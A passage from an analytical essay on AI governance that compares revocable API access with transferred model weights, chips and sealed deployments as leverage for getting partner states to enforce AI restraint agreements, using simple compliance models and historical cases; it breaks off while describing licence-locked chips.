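# Revocable API access or transferred model weights: which gives leverage over partner states' enforcement

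## What is traded, and what does each side risk?

A state that leads in artificial intelligence can offer other states a share of the benefits if they help enforce limits on dangerous AI development. The idea borrows from nuclear diplomacy, in which countries accepted controls on weapons and received help with civilian nuclear energy. The form of the benefit matters because the leading state can either hand it over permanently or supply it continuously and keep the power to cut it off.

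In a hypothetical bargain, a country with a busy port and a growing number of data centres promises to stop smuggled AI chips at customs and to inspect the data centres to check that nobody is training a model beyond the agreed limits. In return, the United States arranges for the country's ministries, hospitals and firms to use the best American models at a price they can afford.

A restraint agreement is the agreement that sets the limits. The provider is the United States, together with the firms under its law, and the partner is the trading country. The partner's enforcement duties are what it has promised to do at its port and in its data centres, and would also include joining sanctions against a state that breaks the limits.

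### Why a partner would shirk

The partner spends money and loses trade when it enforces, but everyone shares the resulting safety. Suppose proper enforcement costs the partner 10 a year in inspectors' pay, lost port business and quarrels with whoever wanted the chips. Suppose it also produces safety worth 100 a year to the world, including 4 to the partner. The world gains 90 overall, but the partner loses 6, so unless someone pays it, it will prefer to leave enforcement to other countries.

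Now the provider adds AI access worth 15 a year, on condition that the enforcement continues. The partner comes out 9 ahead if it enforces and gets nothing if it does not. Without the condition, the partner does better by shirking, which means taking the benefit of 15 while neglecting its duty and avoiding the enforcement cost of 10. The benefit therefore gives the partner a reason to enforce only while receiving it still depends on enforcement, which is no longer the case once the partner has it.

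*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same difficulty as a collective action problem. States may gain collectively from common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore them. Countries with weaker AI sectors have a further reason, since they may fear that signing up to the standards will hold back the industry they hope to build.

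A state can shirk enforcement without an obvious breach, for example by having its inspectorate visit fewer sites or send warnings where it used to send fines. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility of international inspections of large data centres, modelled partly on nuclear safeguards. They expect difficulty getting states to accept inspections, because in high-stakes agreements some governments would fear that others were cheating in secret, and some would fear that inspectors would carry secrets home.

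The temptation can be weaker than the arithmetic implies. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they think the standards serve their own interests. A partner that took the danger from AI seriously might value its own share of the safety at 12 rather than 4, and would then enforce without being offered anything in return. The bargain matters most for states that do not take the danger seriously, or that do but expect others to deal with it.

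### What arrives, and what stays

The provider can pay in several forms, and they differ in what the partner has left if relations break down.

| Benefit | In plain words | What the partner holds after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Specialised processors that train AI models and run them | The chips |
| Fab | A factory that makes chips | The building and the machines |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | A copy that it can run on suitable hardware |
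| Cloud computing | Chips in someone else's data centre, which the user rents over a network | The results of work already done |
| API access | Use of a model over a network, while the weights stay on the provider's computers | The answers already received |

Chips, fabs and model weights are one-off transfers, which the partner keeps whatever it does later. Cloud computing and APIs provide revocable access. An API (application programming interface) lets the partner's software send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back. The provider can meter this connection, slow it or close it (a cutoff).

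The benefits are less separate in practice than in the table, because they depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues stress that a large amount of one resource may be worth little without the others. A partner that receives weights but owns few chips must rent computing power to run the model at scale. If it rents from the provider's firms, it keeps the weights permanently but relies on a revocable service to use them at scale. Chip fabs take so much capital and expertise that Dennis and colleagues think they may be viable only in regions that already do some advanced manufacturing. A fab is therefore not a realistic offer for most partners, which leaves chips, weights and access.

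### Where the idea comes from

In 2023, Ho and colleagues described an early version of this trade, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in which an international partnership of governments and companies would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. States could earn membership and access to the technology by joining a regime of stricter regulation or of limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues called this use of access speculative. They noted that a general-purpose system capable enough to attract members is probably also capable enough to be misused, and that it may be hard to share control of it widely without spreading the danger.

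A year later, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a fuller bargain in *Chips for Peace*, an essay first published in Lawfare and modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It links three commitments. Member states would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) within their own borders. They would share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. And they would act together to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits compensate states for the burden of regulation and controls, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting states that regulate.

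O'Keefe's unranked list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, support for domestic capacity, and cash. A provider can stop some of these completely, some only in part, and some not at all. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the computing hardware and the weights. Benefits therefore have to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". He gives no design that achieves both, and says that the viability of the plan may depend on finding one.

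His penalty for a state that breaks the rules is expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. That threat depends on control of the supply chain. When he wrote, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that advanced AI chips require. But expulsion would stop only future shipments, and the state would keep what it had already received. The allies' role also means that this is not simply one provider facing many dependent partners, since the Netherlands, as the home of ASML, would have its own leverage in any negotiation over enforcement.

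Besides deciding whether access is revocable, a provider can offer a model built for a single task or one a generation behind its best, and can choose how closely to monitor its use. Revocability has the most effect on which side has to trust the other, but neither form of access removes the need for trust. A provider that transfers weights has to trust the partner to keep enforcing, while a partner that receives API access has to trust the provider to keep supplying it. That partner may well ask for more in return, or for firmer promises, before it takes on burdensome duties.

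Dennis and colleagues sort the options by what the provider shares: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. They suggest that states could make these benefits conditional on taking part in international cooperation to reduce the risks of AI. Each category includes both benefits that the provider can revoke and benefits that are permanent or harder to take back. "Resources" covers chips that a country can own, but also cloud computing, which they note a supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw. "Access" covers both APIs and models whose weights anyone can download. "Proceeds" covers cash, which a provider can pay in instalments and stop, and shares in AI companies, which would be harder to take back. A partner can therefore infer very little from a promise to "share access" about what it would keep after a dispute.

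### The two risks

The provider risks that the partner will stop enforcing the restraint agreement once it has received what it was promised. The provider can then lose more than the value of what it gave, because a partner that has received weights or a large stock of chips also holds some of the means to do what the agreement was supposed to prevent. O'Keefe therefore treats defection as a threat to the non-proliferation side of his plan as well as a waste of shared assets.

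The partner risks becoming dependent on a provider that then stops supplying it or threatens to. Dennis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country builds public services and part of its economy on foreign models, and the state that controls those models then threatens to revoke access unless the country adopts a policy it does not want. That policy might have nothing to do with AI safety. A provider might also simply break its promise. A country that had planned around the benefits could then be more vulnerable than before the deal, which gives it a reason to refuse even terms that look generous at signing.

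Dennis and colleagues add that a leading state could apply pressure less obviously, by placing new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade and then offering to ease them in exchange for concessions. The partner would have to provide enforcement to get something it used to be able to buy. Whether such an offer counts as a benefit or a threat depends on what the partner could have expected without it.

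Both risks depend on the partner's fallback, the best AI it could use after a cutoff. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models close to the frontier, and they listed possible redundancy among the main challenges for benefit sharing. A country with a good fallback has less to fear from a cutoff, and so less reason to police its port to avoid one.

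### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no restraint agreement that trades AI benefits for enforcement appears to be in force. Governments have signed many agreements in recent months, and some come close to providing either the benefits or the enforcement.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November has the clearest safety content. Its signatories are nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It commits them to common evaluation methods, accountability and incident reporting (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It does not offer any state access to AI in exchange for enforcement, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed an earlier, non-binding appeal, reported in September (Stanciuc,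 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved slightly toward cooperation on AI safety. In September they agreed to open a channel on the subject, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But just before that summit, Washington moved away from sharing AI's benefits by tightening its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

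The closest thing to an enforcement duty comes from Pax Silica, an American initiative on the security of AI supply chains. In November the United States and nine other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and India, signed its San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). That resembles the port in the hypothetical bargain, but so far the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). The initiative has also produced an explicit condition, though it concerns which side countries choose rather than what anyone may build. In August, Stanciuc (2026, *Pax Silica*) reported on a draft American letter to 35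 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or to a related statement. The letter warned them that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

American export policy is the closest existing parallel to this bargain. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, urged Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states" and to do more against smuggling to China. CNAS (2025), another think tank, recommended stronger enforcement of export controls together with allies, and security safeguards for new data centres in the Gulf. It also advised the government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This amounts to steering partners towards services and away from ownership.

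Both are recommendations, so they show what policy analysts expect to work, not what has worked. Their purpose also differs from that of a restraint agreement. A country that stops chips on their way to China is protecting an American lead and may see little gain in its own safety, so it could well be more tempted to shirk than under a restraint agreement whose aims it shared. Because there is no such agreement to observe, evidence on which form of benefit keeps a partner enforcing has to come from theory, export policy and other fields in which states have made others dependent on a supply.

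## Why does a benefit delivered once stop working as leverage?

A partner that accepts model weights in return for policing its port may intend to keep its promise when it signs, but once it has the weights, enforcing no longer earns it anything. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a party has good reason to make a promise but no longer has reason to keep it when the time comes. This can happen even if the partner signed in good faith and its government has not changed since.

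### A promise worth making but not worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) sets out the problem for economic policy. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If the government could bind itself never to build dams and levees, nobody would build there. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best policy left, and the builders know it. Unless a law forbids building, people build the houses and the army's engineers then build the levees.

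Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one available, given what people have already done and that the government will choose the same way later. The optimal plan is the one with the best result over all periods. The two differ because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government makes the later choice, those actions are in the past, and a government that chooses afresh has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice affected them.

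The problem arises even if everyone agrees on the goal and a farsighted government knows exactly what its policies will do. Patents are another of their examples. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Governments therefore set patent life as a general rule instead of deciding it afresh for each invention.

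In a restraint agreement, the partner is in the government's position and the provider is in the builder's. Whether the provider hands over weights today depends on what it expects the partner's inspectors to be doing in two years. If it expects shirking, it will keep the weights or demand years of enforcement first. The partner loses too, because it wanted the deal but could not make its promise believable. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* describes a starker case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

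### Once the investor has built

Raymond Vernon, who ran a Harvard research project on multinational companies, described a similar pattern in mining and oil in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain how it works. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the investment has to offer good terms. Once the company has put its money into a mine, it cannot move the mine. As local firms learn the business, the government also needs the company less. It then raises taxes or adds conditions, and in the extreme case it seizes the mine. Vernon later summed up the host government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

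A chip fab fits this pattern closely, since the provider's firms cannot move it back home. Model weights fit less closely, because the provider keeps its own copy and can go on selling access to others, so it loses less than a company whose mine a government has seized. But it cannot get the partner's copy back, so its bargaining position with that partner weakens in the same way.

The history of foreign investment supports part of this argument. Governments of developing countries nationalised many foreign-owned mines and oil operations in the 1970s, but the outcomes varied. Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971. Kennecott, an American company that had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

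Later studies reviewed by Eden and colleagues found much weaker evidence that companies lose bargaining power after they invest in manufacturing, especially in high technology. The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the country, because they wanted access to its market. Once they had entered, the carmakers gained power, partly because they had become part of the local economy and partly because they could promise further technology. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology were better able to protect their terms over time. Eden and colleagues conclude that a company's bargaining position need not weaken if it keeps supplying new investment that the country wants.

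These studies mostly measured ownership shares and business terms, which differ considerably from a promise to police a port, but the contrast between copper and cars is relevant to AI. Most of the copper companies' value was fixed in the ground, while the carmakers still had more to offer. A provider that transfers today's weights and has nothing further to offer is more like the copper companies.

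According to *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, international investment agreements now shield investors from renegotiation, so governments have to get contracts right at the start. Outside enforcement can thus partly replace leverage, though it would probably help less with a restraint agreement. Arbitrators can put a price on a seized mine, but it is hard to imagine an award that makes customs officers search containers more carefully. Relying on outsiders may also weaken the parties' own efforts to keep an agreement going. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, points to some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions can have this effect, but it is uncertain how far that applies to states.

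### Paying in instalments

Schelling suggests that people who don't trust each other to keep a large promise divide it into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated, so perhaps neither pays. If they give in many small steps instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small donation, and can keep the other on a "short tether" until the end.

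API access divides the benefit into almost the smallest possible installments, because a provider can renew access every month and meter every request. A single download of the weights delivers the whole benefit up front, so the provider can't withhold it later if the partner state stops enforcing.

Schelling applies the same reasoning to threats. If a donor threatens to end an aid programme, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the programme would hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and a few early cuts can show that the donor is serious. But this works only if both the offence and the penalty come in degrees. A partner can reduce enforcement by degrees, for example by inspecting forty sites instead of fifty. A provider can respond in proportion by trimming an API quota or delaying access to a new model, but it cannot take back part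 of the weights it has already transferred.

Small penalties also need a clear baseline. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling notes that this plan "suffered from implausibility" as a result. A provider that wants to tie computing quotas to inspections would first need to publish the normal quota.

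The timing of benefits also matters. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can renege on it. He proves that every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches a phase with the best terms the agent could get from any such sequence. A provider in the principal's position should therefore promise terms that improve over time. The result assumes that the principal keeps its side of the current agreement, which a partner dependent on foreign access might doubt.

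The provider has another reason to start small when it does not know what kind of partner it is dealing with. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models such a long-term relationship as a trust game in which the principal chooses the size of the project in each period. In a restraint agreement, starting small would mean first offering modest access in return for modest duties.

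### How much enforcement can access buy?

Schelling's instalments work because a party that cheats loses the remaining ones. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser 1980) generalises this to agreements that no court or other outsider can enforce. A party stops cooperating if, and only if, its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In a 1987 chapter with the same title, Telser adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers a violation.

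The model below applies this condition to AI access. It is an original illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate any real country's situation. It resembles models in labour economics, where MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) treat employment as a repeated game and work out which combinations of pay and performance a firm and a worker can sustain.

The model runs in quarters and uses five quantities:

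- b = 10 is what access is worth to the partner each quarter.
- a = 4 is what its fallback is worth each quarter.
- c is what enforcement costs it each quarter, after subtracting its own share of the extra safety.
- d = 0.95 is the discount factor, so a benefit next quarter counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now.
- p = 0.5 is the chance that the provider catches a shirking partner in any one quarter.

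Each quarter, the provider supplies access, and the partner then either enforces or shirks. If the provider catches the partner shirking, it ends access permanently from the next quarter. The partner then relies on its fallback and stops enforcing.

A partner gets b − c each quarter if it keeps the agreement and a each quarter if it is cut off. Keeping the agreement is therefore worth b − a − c more per quarter, and the discounted total over all future quarters is (b − a − c)/(1 − d).

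Shirking for one quarter saves c. With probability p, it also costs the partner that whole total, starting a quarter later. The partner therefore complies if

c ≤ dp(b − a − c)/(1 − d).

The cost c appears on both sides because a partner with expensive duties also has less to lose when the agreement ends. Solving for c gives

c ≤ dp(b − a)/(1 − d + dp).

The right-hand side is the ceiling, the highest enforcement cost at which the partner still complies, and with these numbers it is about 5.4. At a cost of 5, shirking for a quarter saves the partner 5. The agreement is worth 1 more than the fallback each quarter, or 20 in total, and a 50 percent risk of losing that advantage a quarter later is an expected loss of 9.5, so the partner enforces. At a cost of 5.5, the agreement is worth only 10 more in total, the expected loss falls to 4.75, and the partner shirks.

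Checking a single quarter is enough. A partner that shirks undetected faces the same choice in the next quarter, so if it does not gain from shirking once, it will not gain from doing so repeatedly.

Poor inspection lowers the ceiling less than a better fallback does. If the provider catches shirking only 10 percent of the time, the ceiling falls from 5.4 to 3.9. It doesn't fall further because a permanent cutoff is so damaging that even a small risk of it matters. If the fallback is worth 8 instead of 4, the ceiling drops to 1.8, even with the original detection rate.

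A temporary penalty can have much of the effect of a permanent one. If the provider suspends access for a year and then restores the agreement, the ceiling is about 3.8. If the suspension lasts one quarter, the ceiling is 1.9. As Schelling argued about aid, a provider is more likely to carry out a mild penalty than a drastic one, so the shorter cutoff could be the stronger threat in practice. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the provider always carries out its threats.

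Now suppose the provider hands over a permanent benefit at the start, also worth 10 a quarter, and gives nothing afterward. Its present value is 200, the same as that of endless access. The partner gets 10 − c each quarter if it enforces and 10 if it shirks, even after the provider catches it. It has nothing to lose by shirking, so the ceiling is zero. A benefit worth 50 a quarter would also leave the ceiling at zero, since the partner would keep the 50 either way.

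### Weights now, later versions on condition

The result changes if the provider keeps producing better models, because it could then hand over the weights of each new version only while the partner enforces. A partner that lost the right to later versions would still have its last set of weights, but those would become less valuable relative to whatever else it could get.

Suppose the held weights' advantage over the fallback shrinks by a factor r each quarter. In the first quarter after a cutoff the advantage is r(b − a), then r²(b − a), and so on. Discounted back to that first quarter, the total is r(b − a)/(1 − dr). This cushions the partner's loss, so the condition for compliance becomes

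c ≤ dp[(b − a − c)/(1 − d) − r(b − a)/(1 − dr)].

Solving for c gives the earlier ceiling multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − dr).

| What the partner has after a cutoff | Advantage left after a year | Multiplier | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its fallback (API access) | None | 1 | 5.4 |
| Weights, r = 0.8 | 41% | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| Weights, r = 0.95 | 81% | 0.51 | 2.8 |
| Weights, r = 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

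Transferring weights therefore does not necessarily end the provider's leverage. If old weights lose a fifth of their advantage every quarter, the provider gives up only about a sixth of the ceiling by transferring them. If they lose a twentieth, it gives up almost half. Evidence about how quickly AI models become outdated is needed to judge which rate is closer to the truth.

Ageing alone does not create leverage. If the provider transferred one set of weights and promised nothing more, the ceiling on its leverage would be zero however fast those weights aged. If it published later versions for anyone to download, the partner could not lose them by shirking.

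The calculation also assumes that the newest model always stays 6 ahead of the fallback. A provider would lose leverage under either arrangement if its progress stalled while freely available models caught up. The calculation includes only the partner's incentives, so it leaves out the risk that a partner with weights might misuse them after a cutoff. That risk could be a good reason to prefer API access even where r is low.

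### Closing a facility is different from inspecting one

Some duties end once the partner completes a single act, such as shutting a data centre used for prohibited training or handing over a stock of smuggled chips. A one-off transfer can secure such an act if the provider delivers the weights only after the partner has done it. If closing the site costs the partner 50 and the weights are worth 60 to it, the partner gains 10 by closing it, and the provider gets what it wanted before delivering anything.

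*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999), a study of economic inducements in foreign policy, gives several examples of states making bargains of this kind. In 1961 the United States agreed to pay for $5 million of airport facilities in Haiti in return for Haiti's vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States. In 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from East Germany for DM50 billion. Between 1992 and 1994 the United States used money to help persuade Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. In each case the paying state wanted something the other side could finish and others could see.

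Delivering the weights only after the partner has closed its facility moves the risk to the partner. The provider may then be tempted to delay the weights or demand something more, which puts the partner in the position of Vernon's mining company. The two sides can reduce this risk by working in stages, with the provider delivering part of the benefit for each hall of the data centre the partner closes.

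Customs checks, data-centre inspections and sanctions are never finished. A partner that inspected every site this year would have to do it again next year, and a payment for this year's work gives it no reason to do next year's. These duties need benefits that also continue, or at least benefits that the partner expects to receive later. Payment in arrears counts as a continuing benefit, because it works only while another payment is due.

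The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea provided some benefits too early. North Korea was to dismantle its existing reactors and accept full inspections in exchange for fuel oil, two new reactors and an end to trade barriers. The oil and investment began before the most important inspections, which were years away. In late 1998, Drezner saw signs that North Korea would renege after receiving substantial benefits. He also notes that the United States had held back agreed fuel shipments and kept its trade barriers, so neither side had done what it promised.

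Sometimes negotiators can turn a continuing duty into a single act. Schelling observes that two countries may have to destroy an island's usefulness to keep it out of military use. A partner could likewise dismantle a facility's power supply and sell its chips abroad under supervision, so that restarting would be slow and visible. That would leave less to inspect, but it would not stop later shipments of smuggled chips.

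### Could reputation do the work instead?

A partner that received weights and then stopped enforcing might get no further deals. Schelling thought that many agreements hold because cheating would destroy the trust on which later and more valuable agreements depend. Drezner makes a similar point about international regimes, the standing rules and organisations through which states deal with each other. Regimes bring the same governments together repeatedly and collect information about which ones have kept their promises, so a government that cheats may soon find no one willing to offer it further benefits.

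This is a real objection to the idea that only a cutoff of AI access can discipline a partner, but the partner must still have something to lose in the future. Suppose the partner owns its weights permanently but would lose other cooperation worth 2 a quarter, such as trade preferences or a role in setting AI standards, if the provider caught it shirking. The ceiling is then 1.8, by the same formula with 2 in place of b − a. A provider with many other dealings with a partner could therefore transfer weights more freely than one whose only link is the AI agreement.

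Drezner also tested whether promises work better between some governments than others, using data on 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to influence other states with economic or military aid. The United States offered an inducement in 68 of these attempts, and 51 of the offers succeeded. Offers failed 34 percent of the time with non-democracies and 13 percent of the time with democracies. Drezner attributes the gap to the political damage democratic leaders suffer for breaking commitments, the division of powers within their governments, and their more open politics.

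That is moderate evidence that a partner's institutions can make its promises more reliable. But the sample is small, and the United States chose which governments to make offers to. Drezner also describes a successful offer as one that the other side accepted, which doesn't show whether it was still keeping its promise five years later. For a duty that lasts indefinitely, continued compliance matters more than initial acceptance.

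His comparison of the two Koreas offers more direct evidence of the value of an existing supply. In 1971 the United States promised South Korea $1.5 billion in military aid over five years to ease its fears about a withdrawal of American troops. South Korea took the aid and still began work on nuclear weapons. In 1975 Washington threatened to stop military aid, help with nuclear power, and about $500 million in loans and loan guarantees. Within months South Korea cancelled its purchase of a plant that could have produced material for bombs. Aid had not prevented the programme when it came regardless of what South Korea did, but the threat of losing it did much to stop a crucial purchase.

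North Korea had no American trade or aid to lose in 1993, which is one reason Washington eventually had to offer something new. But Drezner's comparison also reveals a weakness in the compliance model. Sanctions by Japan and South Korea, together with a blockade of missile exports, could have cost North Korea almost 7 percent of its national income, about twice the share that South Korea had stood to lose. North Korea still refused to give way because, Drezner argues, it expected more conflict with the United States and feared that any concession would weaken it in the next dispute, for instance by letting inspectors learn about its defences.

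In the model, such fears would raise c, perhaps far above the highest level that AI access could offset. The case for revocable access is therefore stronger for partners that already trust the provider on security. A provider could have a great deal to withdraw from a rival and still get very little enforcement.

### When both sides can see the end

The compliance condition depends on there always being another quarter. Suppose the agreement expires after ten years, or 40 quarters, and the provider supplies access only to get enforcement. In the last quarter the partner has no future access to lose, so it shirks. The provider expects this and withholds access for that quarter. The partner then has nothing to lose in quarter 39 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so on this logic the agreement never starts. Kydland and Prescott point out that this backward reasoning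 cannot start when there is no final period.

Real agreements rarely unravel so completely. If the provider earns money from access, it may keep supplying any partner it has not caught shirking until the end. The partner would then still have one quarter's advantage to lose in quarter 39, so the ceiling would be about 2.9 in that quarter and would fall to zero only in the last one. An uncertain end lowers the ceiling much less than a known one. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that access will end whatever the partner does, the ceiling falls only from 5.4 to 4.9.

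A treaty without an expiry date would remove one obvious last period, but AI could create others. A partner may expect freely available models, or its own, to match the provider's within three years. Access would then stop working as leverage at that date, even if the treaty ran for another twenty years. The provider might also expect to stop needing the partner's help at some point. A partner that suspected this would have less reason to enforce now, since good conduct would not protect its access after that point.

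## What can a provider still withdraw after delivery?

In the compliance model, a cutoff is a single act that takes full effect in the next quarter. Revoking API access comes close to this. With chips or a fab, the provider would stop supplying something the partner needs later, such as repairs or replacements, and the partner might not feel the loss for months or years. How much the provider can withdraw depends on who holds the weights, the hardware and any keys, and on what the delivered goods need to keep working.

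### API access

With an API, the provider's firms keep the model and control access to it. An employee can disable the partner's accounts, and its requests will start failing within minutes. The provider can also limit access without ending it, by switching off a feature or moving the partner to an older model.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, traces this control to the fact that software, including a trained model, is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. An API lets someone use the tool without getting the file. A developer that makes users log in can shut out anyone who breaks the rules, or remove a capability that turns out to be harmful.

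According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to block foreign nationals' access to two models already on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. Users abroad had never held the weights, so Anthropic had nothing to recover from them.

After a cutoff, the partner keeps its own data, the answers it has already received and the software it built around the model. A hospital would still own its triage program, but would have to connect it to a different model and test it again. If the provider had adapted a model to the partner's language or medical records, the partner would lose the adapted model too, since its weights are stored on the provider's computers. A large collection of saved answers can help train another model, a technique called distillation, so even API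 access gives the partner a little of the benefit permanently.

### A cloud region on the partner's soil

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one unit. When one of the provider's firms builds a region in the partner country, the firm still owns the hardware there and controls the software that manages accounts, permissions and updates. The partner gets faster responses and can keep its records within its borders, but the provider can end the service about as quickly as it can close an API. The partner then keeps only the data it has copied elsewhere in a form it can read.

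The partner gains physical control of the site, which an API would not give it. This puts the cloud company in the position of Vernon's mining company. A government that seized the buildings after a cutoff would hold a large stock of chips and might obtain any unencrypted weights on the servers, though it would have to run the equipment without the company's help. The threat of seizure could make the company reluctant to carry out a cutoff, and the company would probably lobby its own government against one.

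Control also weakens if a local company runs the region with its own staff under a licence from the provider's firm. The provider can then stop updates and technical support but cannot simply close the accounts. The service would keep working at first but become less secure as flaws went unpatched.

### Sealed deployment

A sealed deployment runs the model in a building the partner controls, on hardware designed to stop the partner from copying the weights. The provider encrypts the weights before sending them, so the partner cannot use them without a key. The partner's machines use confidential computing, a feature of some processors that keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia has included this feature in its main data-centre chips since the H100.

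Before it releases the key, the provider asks for an attestation, which is a signed report from the processor identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer placed in the processor. If the provider accepts the report, it sends the key into the protected area, where the processor decrypts the weights and runs the model. The partner's staff send questions and get answers without seeing the weights.

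The key can also expire. The software in the protected area might delete it after 30 days unless the provider sends a new one, so the provider can cut the partner off by withholding the replacement.

Large cloud firms already sell air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet or to the provider. In 2025 Google began to offer its Gemini models on the air-gapped version of its cloud, using Nvidia hardware with confidential computing. Amazon and Microsoft run air-gapped regions for American intelligence agencies. Customers buy these systems largely because they keep working when the outside network does not, but the lack of a connection also prevents the provider from sending a command to stop them. A provider can revoke an air-gapped deployment only if its keys expire by themselves, in which case someone has to carry each renewal into the building.

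A longer interval between renewals is more convenient for the partner and slows the cutoff. The compliance model can show how much leverage this costs. Suppose that the benefit runs on for m extra quarters after the provider catches the partner, and that the partner, which no longer has anything to protect, stops enforcing at once. Shirking still saves c in the first quarter. With probability p it now also saves c in each of the m extra quarters, before the partner loses the agreement. Collecting the terms gives

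c ≤ dᵐ × dp(b − a)/(1 − d + dp),

which is the earlier ceiling multiplied by 0.95 for each extra quarter. A delay of one year lowers the ceiling from 5.4 to 4.4, and a delay of two years lowers it to 3.6. Monthly keys would therefore cost the provider almost nothing in leverage, and even annual keys would leave most of it. The formula does leave out one cost of delay. A partner that knows it will lose access in a year can spend the year finding another supplier, which improves its fallback.

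#### What physical possession puts at risk

A sealed deployment depends entirely on secrets inside machines in the partner's own building. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract the keys stored on it. They discuss checks on where chips are, but attestation also relies on a secret in the chip. A government has more time and better laboratories than an ordinary thief, and it could work on the chip with nobody from the provider present.

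If the seal fails once, the partner has the plain weights permanently, and the provider may not find out. This possibility weakens the threat of a cutoff even if the partner never tries to open the seal. Suppose the partner believes it has a one-in-four chance of opening the seal after a cutoff and using the model indefinitely. It expects to lose only three-quarters of the model's advantage over its fallback, so the ceiling drops by a quarter, from 5.4 to 4.1.

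Shevlane considered local copies with built-in protections but still preferred the cloud, because a user without a local copy has nothing to modify. A provider that offers sealed deployment could limit its losses by supplying a model one generation behind its best, but this would make the offer less attractive to the partner.

### Chips

A partner that buys AI chips today can run them for as long as they last. The provider can refuse to sell replacements, honour warranties or supply software updates, but it cannot switch the chips off. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, states that its products contain no hardware tracking or kill switches.

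Under these conditions, the provider's leverage depends on how soon the partner needs to replace its chips. If the chips will last another five years and the provider can only refuse the next order, the formula for delayed cutoffs gives a ceiling of 1.9. The ceiling rises back towards 5.4 as the replacement date approaches. The partner is therefore most tempted to shirk just after a big delivery. Shipping the chips in small lots over several years would avoid such a long period in which the partner has little to lose.

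#### Licences that run out

Several researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed design. Each licence is a small file that specifies the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it allows, and a serial number that prevents the owner from using it twice. A regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature.

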